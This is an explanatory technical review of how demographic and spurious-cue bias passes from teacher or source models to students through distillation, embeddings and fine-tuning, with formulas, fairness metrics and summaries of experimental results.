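# Bias passed on through knowledge distillation and representation transfer, and whether debiasing the source or the student removes it

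## How one model learns from another, and how bias is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It is the best known of several methods for building a new model from an existing one rather than from data alone. The existing model (the source) may contribute its answers, its internal representations or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The new model (the target) then starts with much of what the source learned, which can include biases such as higher error rates for one group of people or reliance on a cue unrelated to the task. Most controlled experiments on how much of this bias carries over date from 2020 to 2024.

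### Why developers reuse models

Distillation is usually used to produce a model that takes less computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noted that training can use a huge amount of computation and need not run in real time, whereas a model that serves many users has to answer quickly and with little computation. So they first trained a large, slow model, in one case ten speech-recognition networks whose predictions were averaged, and then trained a single network to reproduce its predictions. In the speech-recognition case, the single network kept more than 80% of the ten networks' gain in accuracy over one ordinary network.

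The same need for small models remains in 2026. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with 744 million parameters that turns text, images, audio and video into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an input and that other software can search or classify. Comparable models typically have several billion parameters, too many for a device that has to work offline or a service that has to reply immediately.

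Reuse is also the norm among developers of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and found a growing group of developers who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on the same site and maps family trees with many generations of derivatives. A developer who starts from a later generation may have no way to inspect the original model's training data. By Longpre and colleagues' count, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

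### Matching the teacher's outputs

A classifier first computes a raw score for every possible answer. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for answer i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over all answers j, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Higher values make the probabilities more even.

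Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a photo labelled "cat", to which a teacher assigns 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. Unlike the label alone, these probabilities indicate that this cat looks more like a fox than like a dog. Probabilities used as training labels are called soft targets. If those figures are for a temperature of T = 1, raising it to T = 4 changes them to roughly 37%, 27%, 20% and 15%. The order stays the same, but the wrong answers count for much more in training.

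The student trains on soft targets and true labels together, and a single number sets the balance:

Loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × teacher-matching loss

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over the examples. The label loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the student's probability for the correct answer y at T = 1. The teacher-matching loss is −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and pᵢ is the student's, both at the same raised temperature. The imitation weight α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the undistilled student, a model of the same size and design trained on the same data without a teacher. At α = 1, training doesn't use the true labels.

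Hinton and colleagues multiplied the teacher term by T² because raising the temperature shrinks that term's effect on the student by about that factor. They set the temperature back to 1 after training. They generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) used α = 0.8 for its main experiments. Other papers, including Fang and colleagues', write the loss as label loss plus λ times a teacher term. Ignoring the loss's overall scale, λ equals α / (1 − α), so an α of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 4.

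One purpose of the label term, according to Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) in *Teacher's pet*, is to keep incorrect teacher predictions from overwhelming the student. At T = 1, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out, the two-part loss is the same as ordinary training against one blended target, (1 − α) × the true label + α × the teacher's probabilities. The student is therefore most likely to learn the errors that the teacher makes confidently. Suppose there are two possible answers, α is 0.8, and the teacher puts 70% on the wrong one. The blend then has 56% on the wrong answer, and a student that fits it perfectly gets the case wrong even though the label was right. If the teacher had put 60% on the wrong answer, the blend would have 48% there, and the same student would get the case right.

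Soft targets can also carry bias when the teacher makes no errors. For example, a teacher might label every photo of a doctor correctly but give "nurse" a probability of 30% when the doctor is a woman and 5% when the doctor is a man. An audit of its labels would not detect this association, but the student trains on soft targets that contain it.

Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a student whose training set contained no 3s. The student still made only 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. After they raised one constant, the offset that the student adds to its score for "3", it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Handwritten digits are an easy case, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how strong the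 effect is elsewhere. Still, cleaning a student's own data does not necessarily remove what its teacher learned from other data.

Some theory points the other way. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) prove that for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, students trained with and without a teacher converge on the same solution, though the distilled student reaches it more efficiently. They also cite experiments from 2025 in which, given enough data, a distilled student did no better than the same model trained directly on the true labels. If these results held generally, a teacher would have no lasting effect on its student, good or bad. However, the proof assumes that the teacher is already the best fit to the data from which the undistilled student would learn. It therefore doesn't cover a teacher with faults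 that the student's own data lack, which is the case that matters most for inherited bias.

A student language model can learn to match the teacher's outputs by training on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or on text that the teacher generated.

### Reusing embeddings and weights

Outputs are only the last stage of a model's computation. Feature distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's embeddings as well. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, introduced it with this loss:

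½ × ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

For an input x, u(x) is the output of a middle layer of the teacher, and v(x) is the output of a middle layer of the student. The student's layer is usually narrower, so a small trainable mapping, r, converts its output to the teacher's size. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. Romero and colleagues trained the lower half of the student this way, then trained the whole student with ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their student reached 91.61% accuracy with about 2.5 million parameters, while the teacher reached 90.18% with about 9 million.

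In fine-tuning, the developer takes the source's weights and continues training them on data for a new task, instead of training a student to imitate the source. The developer may freeze some of the weights, or freeze all of them and train only a small classifier on the source's embeddings. Organisations with a large store of embeddings from an old model can also train its replacement to produce compatible embeddings, so that they don't have to recompute the store.

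Current systems combine these routes. The text part of EmbeddingGemma 2 starts from the weights of Gemma 4, an earlier Google model. Its image encoder also comes from Gemma 4 and is trained further, while its audio encoder is an exact copy that stays frozen. During part of the training, Schechter Vera and colleagues also minimise the squared distance between the new model's embeddings and those of a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2. A bias in the finished model could thus come from Gemma 4 through the weights, from Gemini Embedding 2 through the target embeddings, or from the training data, and ruling out one of these sources would not rule out the others.

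### What bias means here

Research on transfer uses "bias" to mean several faults. A model may have higher error rates for some demographic groups than for others, or give some groups a favourable answer more often. It may rely on a spurious correlation, where a feature is linked to the label in the training data but does not determine it. If most training photos of cows show grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach. A model's representations may also encode stereotyped associations, such as placing "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". These faults overlap, since a cue that works for most people but fails for a minority also produces unequal error rates.

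Several theory papers on distillation use "bias" in its statistical sense, which is different from unfairness. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the true label and the average prediction of many models trained on different training sets, and variance is the scatter of the individual models around that average. Zhou and colleagues report that distillation raises bias and lowers variance. Soft targets differ from the true labels, so the average student ends up somewhat further from those labels, whoever the examples concern. The rise in bias is therefore not a finding about fairness. Zhou and colleagues also traced poorer distillation to particular training examples on which the reduction of variance dominates. Lukasik and colleagues examined whether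 these were the examples from the classes that distillation harms, and concluded that the two ideas may be complementary.

A systematic error that falls mainly on one group is a bias in both the statistical and the fairness sense. From here on, "bias" means only that a model serves some people worse than others or relies on a wrong cue.

### Measures of bias

Average accuracy hides bias because it weights each group by its size. If P(g) is the share of group g in the population and acc(g) the model's accuracy on it, average accuracy is the sum of P(g) × acc(g) over all groups, and a small group barely moves it. The simplest remedy is to report the lowest figure:

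Worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

Groups here may be demographic, or may combine a label with a spurious cue, such as cows on beaches.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou use two common measures of how much a model's answers differ between groups in binary decisions. Let Y be the true answer, Ŷ the model's answer and G the group, with 1 for the positive answer. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) is the share of group g that receives the positive answer.

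Demographic parity difference = max over g of P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − min over g of P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)

Equalized odds difference = the larger of the true positive gap and the false positive gap

The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of actual positives in group g that the model classifies as positive. The true positive gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates across groups. The false positive gap is the same calculation with Y = 0, so it compares how often people in each group wrongly receive the positive answer. Each gap is zero when its rate is the same for every group.

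Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another. The demographic parity difference is the gap between these rates, 15 percentage points. Among applicants who would repay, the model approves 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Among those who would not, it approves 12% and 8%. These gaps are 10 and 4 points, and the equalized odds difference is the larger of the two, 10 points.

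Demographic parity and equalized odds can give different results because only equalized odds takes the true answers into account. In one of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's tests, on synthetic images with colour standing in for the demographic attribute, the teacher classified everything correctly. Its equalized odds difference was zero, but its demographic parity difference was 3.64 points. When a model makes no errors, a demographic parity difference only reflects that the positive answer is true more often in some groups than in others. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou advise caution with the measure where these base rates differ widely. Both differences can also shrink because the model got worse for the better-served group. Worst-group accuracy does not improve in that case, which is a reason to report it as well.

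### Two baselines

Judging a distilled student requires comparing it with both its teacher and the same student model trained without distillation. To see why, suppose group A makes up 80% of the people a model serves and group B makes up the other 20%.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 85% | 93.0% | 10 |
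| Undistilled student | 90% | 84% | 88.8% | 6 |
| Distilled student | 94% | 82% | 91.6% | 12 |

Distillation raises average accuracy, the usual measure of success, by 2.8 points over the undistilled student and brings it close to the teacher's. Among 1,000 people, though, the distilled student gives 32 more correct answers for group A and 4 fewer for group B. The gap between the groups widens from 6 points to 12, and worst-group accuracy falls from 84% to 82%.

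Inheritance means that a target is more biased than it would have been without the source, in the direction of the source's bias. The distilled student shows inheritance because its gap is 12 points, compared with 6 for the undistilled student, and the teacher also serves group B worse. Amplification means that the target is more biased than the source itself. The distilled student shows this too, since the teacher's gap is 10 points.

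Inheritance and amplification need not occur together. If the distilled student's gap had been 8 points, it would have inherited bias without amplifying it. Suppose instead that its gap was still 12 points but the undistilled student's was 14, because small models sometimes struggle with rare cases on their own. The distilled student would still be more biased than its teacher, but distillation would have reduced the bias. A researcher who compared the student only with its teacher would wrongly blame distillation. The teacher's figures are still needed to tell whether a student has reproduced its teacher's bias or amplified it.

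Real results can resemble those in the table. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000. Average accuracy rose by 3.10 points, but it fell by 5.94 points for Asian men and by 2.38 for Black women. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation research still tends to report the headline score and treat subgroup behaviour as a specialised topic, even though matching the teacher's headline score doesn't show that the student matches its behaviour on subgroups.

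Researchers who have made such comparisons disagree about what generally happens. Some hold that a student copies and exaggerates its teacher's errors on the groups the teacher serves worst. Others trace the bias to the source's embeddings and argue that it survives any later adaptation. Still others find that the target's bias depends mostly on its own training data and little on the source. In some experiments, distillation left a small model fairer than it would have been without a teacher.

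## The view that a student copies and exaggerates its teacher's bias

Many researchers hold that a student learns its teacher's biases and often exaggerates them. *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025) treats it as a known problem that a student trained on a teacher's probabilities can inherit or even amplify any bias in them. Research on rare classes often starts from the same premise. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, argues that a teacher trained on many examples of some classes and few of others favours the common classes and offers little guidance on the rare ones. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adds that ordinary distillation can then further reduce the student's accuracy on rare classes.

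The argument starts with the teacher-matching loss, which does not use the true label. A student lowers this loss by copying the teacher's outputs, whether they are right or wrong, and only the label loss penalizes it for copying the errors.

### When the teacher outweighs the label

The teacher in the earlier example puts 70% on a wrong answer and 30% on the true one. At T = 1, the blended target puts 0.7α on the wrong answer and the rest on the true one, so which answer gets more weight depends on α.

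| Imitation weight α | Target for the true answer | Target for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

More generally, let m be the teacher's probability for its wrong answer minus its probability for the true one. The wrong answer wins when α > 1 / (1 + m). In the example, m is 0.4, so the tipping point is about 0.71. Since m can't exceed 1, no teacher can outweigh the label when α is 0.5 or less. When α is 0.9, a teacher outweighs the label even if it gives the wrong answer 56% and the true one 44%.

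*PCoreSet* (2025) formalises this view for teachers whose predictions cluster around a few typical answers. The student's predictions also cluster, and each cluster's centre is a weighted average of the label and the teacher's prediction, with weight α on the teacher. Lowering α moves the centres towards the labels, but some of the teacher's pattern remains unless α is zero.

All of this concerns examples in the student's training data that the teacher gets wrong. There may be very few of these if the student trains on the same data as the teacher did. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023), Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues trained one teacher on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. It classified 99.97% of its training images correctly, and 72.52% of new ones. Another of their teachers reached only 78% on its own training images from ImageNet, a larger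 benchmark with 1,000 classes. But when a teacher is as accurate on its training data as the first, almost every blended target favours the true class at any α, so any copying of errors has to show up mostly on new inputs.

### How errors reach new inputs

A student can inherit its teacher's mistakes even from examples the teacher classifies correctly. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022) demonstrates this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Many different boundaries between the classes can give every training example the right label, but far fewer also reproduce the teacher's scores. With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, so a student that matches the teacher's scores on 21 suitably independent examples must have the same weights and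 offset as the teacher. It will then repeat every mistake the teacher makes on new inputs.

In one of Ojha and colleagues' tests, distilled students picked up part of their teacher's preference for recognising objects by shape instead of texture. The teacher had acquired this preference by training on photographs repainted in random artistic styles. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, about 81% of the teacher's correct answers matched the shape, compared with 21% for an undistilled student. Students distilled on ordinary photographs reached 26% with a low weight on the teacher and 50% with a high one. At the high weight, accuracy also fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%. The researchers wanted the preference for shape, but a preference for a spurious cue could presumably be passed on in the same way.

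The students also became easier to fool with images altered to fool their teacher. These images fooled a distilled student 52% of the time, compared with 44% for an undistilled one. Both effects nearly vanished when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network, two designs that process images quite differently. So in the experiments by Ojha and colleagues, how much a student copied its teacher's flaws depended on how similar the two models were.

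### Losses in the worst classes

The best-known measurements come from Lukasik and colleagues, who tested whether distillation helps every class. Much of their work used self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same design. The models were ResNets, a standard family of image networks numbered by how many layers they have. In the long-tailed datasets, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

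| Data and model | Change in average accuracy, in points | Change in the worst classes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | +1.93 | +2.53 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed, ResNet-56 | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-10 long-tailed, ResNet-56 | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst one) |

All changes are relative to an undistilled student. On ImageNet the harm extended to roughly the 40 worst classes out of 1,000. Few images are involved. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 per class, so a loss of 2.6 points over ten classes means 13 more errors among 500 images, while the average gain means about 210 fewer errors among 50,000. The ten worst classes also need not be the same ones before and after distillation, which makes the figure sensitive to chance. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, in *What is Left After Distillation?*, later guarded against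 this by repeating each training run five times and counting only the classes with statistically significant changes. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the losses Lukasik and colleagues found, because the ten worst classes lost accuracy in all six pairings of ResNets they tried on ImageNet, by between 0.43 and 3.80 points.

To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the 100 classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy on test images. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained without distillation, so this comparison suggests that the student both inherited and amplified the teacher's errors. Lukasik and colleagues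 concluded that the student had absorbed, and sometimes amplified, the errors the teacher made confidently. They then tested remedies that reduce the teacher's weight on classes where it makes such errors.

The diagnosis is plausible, though it rests on a correlation. The student assigned less probability to the true answer in every group, including those where its accuracy improved, so that change alone doesn't distinguish the harmed classes from the rest. The blended-target arithmetic doesn't explain the results either. The ImageNet experiments used α = 0.2, at which the target always favours the true label, yet the worst classes lost accuracy. The CIFAR experiments trained on the teacher's probabilities alone, yet on ordinary CIFAR-100 the worst classes gained accuracy. If confident errors are the cause, they must act less directly. For example, a student that can't fit every ImageNet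 photograph would get a weaker training signal towards the true label on the photographs its teacher classified poorly.

The harmed cases all seem to have too little data to learn some of the classes well. But scarce data doesn't reliably predict harm, since the rare classes of long-tailed CIFAR-10 benefited. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that some classes can be learned from a few examples, in which case the teacher has something useful to pass on.

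They also looked for the effect among people, in the census experiment where average accuracy rose but accuracy for Asian men and Black women fell. They distilled a forest of 500 decision trees into a single tree, with α = 0.9. Balanced accuracy, the average used here, counts high and low earners equally, and it rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. The paper's appendix breaks the losses down by income. The 5.94-point loss for Asian men applies only to low earners in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander". High-earning men in that category gained 19.63 points, so accuracy for the group as a whole rose if more than about 23% of them were high earners. The 2.38-point loss for Black women applies only to high earners, while low earners lost 0.14 points.

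In the breakdown by sex, however, the distilled tree predicted high incomes for men more often, both correctly and incorrectly. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points for high-earning men and 2.4 for high-earning women, while it fell by 2.2 for low-earning men and rose by 0.4 for low-earning women. The tables give only these changes, not the rates before distillation, so they do not show whether the equalized odds difference widened. Some groups are also so small that a few people can change the result. Accuracy for high-earning American Indian women fell by 66.67 points, which could come from new errors on two people out of three. The experiment shows that distillation's effects differ between groups, but it is weak evidence that distillation disadvantages Asian men or Black women in general.

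### A fair student with an unfair teacher

Ojha and colleagues ran a more direct test on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender and seven racial categories. They trained a teacher and a student, both small ResNets, to classify gender. The teacher trained on 4,000 images from each of six categories and none from the one they call Race 3. The student trained on only 3,850 images, including 2,000 from Race 3. They chose this mix so that a model trained on it would do about equally well on every race.

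Without a teacher, the student did roughly that. The teacher was more accurate overall but relatively poor on Race 3. After distillation on the student's own data, which was designed to be balanced, the student's overall accuracy rose, but its accuracy on Race 3 rose less than on the other races. The student had become unfair in the same direction as its teacher, which meets the definition of inheritance, even though Race 3 made up more than half of its training images.

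Race 3 still gained accuracy, so worst-group accuracy probably improved even as the gap between groups widened. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether equality between groups matters more than accuracy for the worst-served group. Race 3 also had the most examples in the student's own data, so it may have had the least to learn from any teacher. Distilling from an equally accurate but fair teacher would have shown how much of the gap came from the teacher's bias. The published chart gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

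### From copying to exaggeration

A perfect copy would be exactly as biased as its teacher. To be more biased, a student has to depart from the teacher, and in a particular direction. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) separates success at imitation from success at the real task with an identity that, for squared errors, comes to this:

Student's error = teacher's error + imitation error + 2 × average of (truth − teacher) × (teacher − student)

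If the truth is 10 and the teacher answers 8, a student that answers 7 exaggerates the teacher's error. Its squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, where the terms are the teacher's squared error, the squared difference between student and teacher, and twice the product of the teacher's error and that difference. A student that answers 9 is just as close to the teacher, but the last term is negative because the student moved toward the truth, so its squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. A developer therefore can't tell from how closely a student matches its teacher whether the student has exaggerated the teacher's error or reduced it.

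A mathematical result gives reason to expect the departures to be systematic. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied a model that fits a curve to data while paying a penalty for complexity. Any set of training labels splits into independent components. Training keeps the fraction d / (d + c) of each component, where d is larger for components the penalty favours more and c sets the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation trains the same kind of model on the first model's outputs, so it shrinks the components again.

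If a strong component has d = 9, a weak one has d = 1, and c stays at 1, ordinary training keeps 90% of the strong component and 50% of the weak one. One round of self-distillation leaves 81% and 25%, and a second leaves 73% and 12.5%. In the theorem, c changes from round to round, but the weak components still shrink faster. Mobahi and colleagues show that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its data, but that further rounds make the model too simple. With enough rounds, the solution collapses to zero.

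Repeated distillation also hurt the worst classes in one of Lukasik and colleagues' experiments. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 3.0% without distillation, 0.9% after one round and zero after two. Average accuracy stayed above its undistilled level of 44.2% in all three rounds. This would be expected if rare classes depended on weak components, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

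Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, and not by solving the penalised problem that Mobahi and colleagues analysed. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a counterpart for gradient descent in linear regression. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. By time t it has covered the fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance along a direction, where λ measures the variation in that direction. If the teacher stops at time T, a student trained on its outputs for a time s covers

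(1 − e^(−λs)) × (1 − e^(−λT))

of the distance to the solution that fits the original labels. The theorem compares the two models at moments when they have got equally far along a strong direction, and proves that the student has then got less far along any weaker one.

For example, if λ is twice as large for the strong direction as for the weak one, a teacher stopped when it has covered 90% of the strong direction will have covered 68% of the weak one. A student trained for the same time covers 81% of the strong direction and 47% of the weak one. When the teacher had covered 81% of the strong direction, it had already covered 56% of the weak one, so the student is more lopsided than the teacher was at the same stage. Developers often stop training early, but if either model trains until it stops improving, the formula gives no exaggeration.

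The theorem doesn't refer to groups of people, but it would imply a result about demographic bias if the features needed to serve a minority lay along weak directions and a misleading cue lay along a strong one. That may be common, since a small group contributes little to the overall variation in a dataset, but neither paper proves it. A minority could also be easy to recognise from a strong feature, or the misleading cue could be weak, and then the same exaggeration would reduce the bias. The proof also assumes a linear model, squared error and a student that sees only the teacher's outputs, though Nagarajan and colleagues found the same tendency in small neural networks trained with the usual classification loss.

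They also found a related exaggeration in the outputs of larger networks. In their image experiments, the student tended to be even less confident than the teacher when the teacher had low confidence in its answer. In most of their language experiments, the student was more confident than the teacher when the teacher was already confident.

The same mechanism can make a student more accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues randomly mislabeled 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images. These labels fit no general pattern, so the teacher learned them slowly and had low confidence in them, and the student learned them even less. The student's accuracy on new images was 72.7%, compared with 69.8% for an identical teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes self-distillation in linear regression as pure noise removal, and *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026)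 proves that it reaches the lowest prediction error within a broad class of methods that shrink components in this way.

Those results, however, concern error averaged over everyone. A mislabelled photograph and a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual case can be hard for a model to tell apart, because both disagree with the main patterns in the data. Discarding weak patterns removes noise, but it may also remove what the model learned about unusual cases. Whether discarding them helps overall also depends on the teacher. Nagarajan and colleagues found that distillation improved the student when the teacher had fitted all of CIFAR-100, but made it worse when the teacher had fitted only half. They suggest that the second teacher had not yet learned some important directions, and that distillation further hinders the student from learning them.

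### Newer and larger tests

The largest test of whether students favour their teachers' errors is in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025). It covered more than 4,000 models trained on images, audio and text, with α set at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. It measured how much distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. One comparison model was trained without a teacher, and another with a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

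Where the real teacher had a substantial effect, the student's agreement with it usually rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers, and the imbalance grew with α. This comes close to confirming the view directly, but part of the imbalance may arise because agreement on errors has more room to rise. Two competent models already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right, but they often make different mistakes. The result therefore shows that errors transfer, but not that they transfer more readily than knowledge.

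Mason-Williams and colleagues also report some evidence against the view, since a student that barely resembles its teacher can't have copied much of its bias. In many of their experiments, the student resembled its teacher only slightly more than the comparison models did, and the dummy teacher often produced the best accuracy. Higher temperatures reduced the transfer further.

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) measured reliance on spurious correlations directly, as the drop in accuracy from ordinary test cases to cases where the spurious cue misleads. They tested nine training methods, eight of them designed to reduce this reliance, on four image and language datasets. On average, the drop was larger for students than for their teachers, and larger for distilled students than for students trained without distillation. A bigger teacher didn't reliably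 reduce the drop, and in one case it increased a small student's drop from 6.5 to 8.1 points. There were exceptions, including test cases that students got right and their teachers got wrong.

The comparison with undistilled students shows the same pattern as the FairFace result. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary cases but typically changed it by no more than a point in either direction on misleading ones, so the gap between them grew. Cheng and colleagues suspect that imitation adds spurious cues of its own, but a student that learned only the teacher's skill on ordinary cases would produce the same numbers.

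In language models, whether a student picks up its teacher's error depends partly on the matching loss. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless error in a set of teachers, which learned to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. The students almost never did this at first. They then wrote their own answers and were trained to match the teachers' probabilities word by word. With forward KL, the standard loss, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. With reverse KL, which several recent training recipes use, it rose by less than 0.05.

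The difference comes from how each loss weights a rare choice. Under forward KL, the pull towards the teacher's error depends on the gap between the two models' probabilities. Under reverse KL, it is also multiplied by the student's own probability of making the error, so a student that almost never makes it is barely pulled towards it. When the teacher's probability of the error is 20% and the student's is 0.07%, Li and colleagues calculate an initial pull of 0.4 under forward KL and about 0.008 under reverse KL.

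The protection from reverse KL is fragile. With five times as much training, three of eight students in one setting picked up the error. In the same model family, students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. Social stereotypes are more likely to resemble this last case than the planted error, because teacher and student usually learn from similar text, so the student will already produce some stereotypes.

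Li and colleagues also found that a common way of testing can miss an inherited error. In the distilled students of one model family, the early endings appeared when the students sampled from their probabilities, as deployed chatbots commonly do, but not when they always chose the most likely next word. A bias audit that records only a model's single most likely answer could therefore overlook a stereotype that appears in one reply out of five.

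## The view that bias in a source's embeddings survives adaptation

A source can pass on bias even if the target never trains on its answers. Developers often train only a small classifier on the embeddings of a large model, so the classifier's input contains any defect in those embeddings. The embeddings may represent one group's cases so poorly that no classifier can tell them apart, or they may associate group membership with a particular label.

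Researchers who hold this view doubt that balanced data for the new task will remove the bias. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues conclude in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (2022) that developers have to correct the bias while training the embedding because they can't correct it in the classifier. Salman, Jain and colleagues report in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) that a source's bias can persist in the target model even when the target dataset is free of it.

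### How an embedding can limit a classifier

Suppose only one dimension of an embedding is related to the correct label. For group A, positive cases centre on +3 along this dimension and negative cases on −3. For group B, the centres are +0.5 and −0.5. Within each cluster, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and both labels are equally common.

The best dividing point is zero for both groups. It classifies 99.9% of group A correctly but only 69% of group B, whose two clusters mostly overlap. Adding more cases from group B to the training data leaves the best dividing point at zero, so it doesn't reduce errors. A more complicated classifier doesn't help either, because the embedding places cases with different labels at the same points.

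Balanced data would help with a different defect, in which the embedding contains useful information about group B but the classifier ignores it. Suppose a second dimension separates group B's labels, with centres at +3 and −3, while the first dimension is useful only for group A. A classifier trained on group A alone would ignore the second dimension and get half of group B wrong. A classifier trained equally on both groups could add the two values and get 98% of each group right.

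An embedding can also mix the label with a misleading cue. If a classifier must predict age, and the embedding's only relevant dimension is the sum of an age signal and a gender signal, the classifier can't use the age signal without also using the gender signal, however well balanced its training data are.

### Rare classes in a frozen embedding

Dullerud and colleagues studied deep metric learning, which trains a network to produce embeddings that are close together for images with the same label and far apart for images with different labels. Face recognition and image search often use such embeddings. To create a known imbalance, they removed 90% of the training images for 50 randomly chosen species from a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They added images of the other species to keep the total the same, and repeated the experiment with ten different selections. They then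 froze each network and trained new classifiers on its embeddings of the original, balanced photographs.

With one training method, the removal widened the gap between the reduced species and the others from 1.7 to 21.2 percentage points, measured by how often an image's nearest neighbour in the embedding belonged to the same species. A classifier trained on the balanced photographs had an accuracy gap of 13.1 points, compared with 1.4 when the embedding had also come from balanced data. Across four training methods, this gap rose from 1.4–2.0 points to 13.1–17.9 points. In a similar experiment with cars, a milder imbalance of 40 to 60 also widened the gaps.

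The paper's introduction reports a larger gap, up to 45.9%, in recall, the share of each class's images that the classifier identifies. The corresponding gap with a balanced embedding was already 35.7%, so the imbalance added about 10 points. Dullerud and colleagues suspect that the rest comes mainly from their method of averaging over classes.

The groups in this experiment are whole species, so the experiment is closer to research on rare classes than to a test of how a model treats different people. Still, it isolates the effect of the embedding well, because the classifiers had balanced data and performed almost equally on both sets of species when the embedding was sound.

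### Correcting the embedding during training

Under one of Dullerud and colleagues' definitions, an embedding is fair if the average squared distance between cases with the same label is equal across groups, and so is the average squared distance between cases with different labels. In the example with overlapping clusters, if each group is compared only with itself, the same-label average is 2 for both groups, but the different-label average is 38 for group A and 3 for group B.

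Their correction, PARADE, trains two embeddings at the same time on top of a shared network. One groups images by label and the other by a sensitive attribute such as skin tone. The loss is:

Loss = label loss + a × attribute loss − r × correlation

The constants a and r set the weight of each term. A small extra network transforms the attribute embedding before the correlation is computed. Training adjusts this network to maximize the correlation, but reverses the sign of the adjustment for the two embeddings, which makes them less correlated. The developer then discards the attribute embedding and keeps the other. Because both came from the same network, the remaining embedding can still contain some information about the attribute.

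The results were mixed. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, PARADE reduced the nearest-neighbour gap between lighter and darker skin tones from 12.2 to 8.5 points, but the accuracy gap of a classifier trained on the embedding rose from 8.2 to 13.1 points. On another set of faces, the accuracy gap between racial groups fell from 1.2 to 0.9 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

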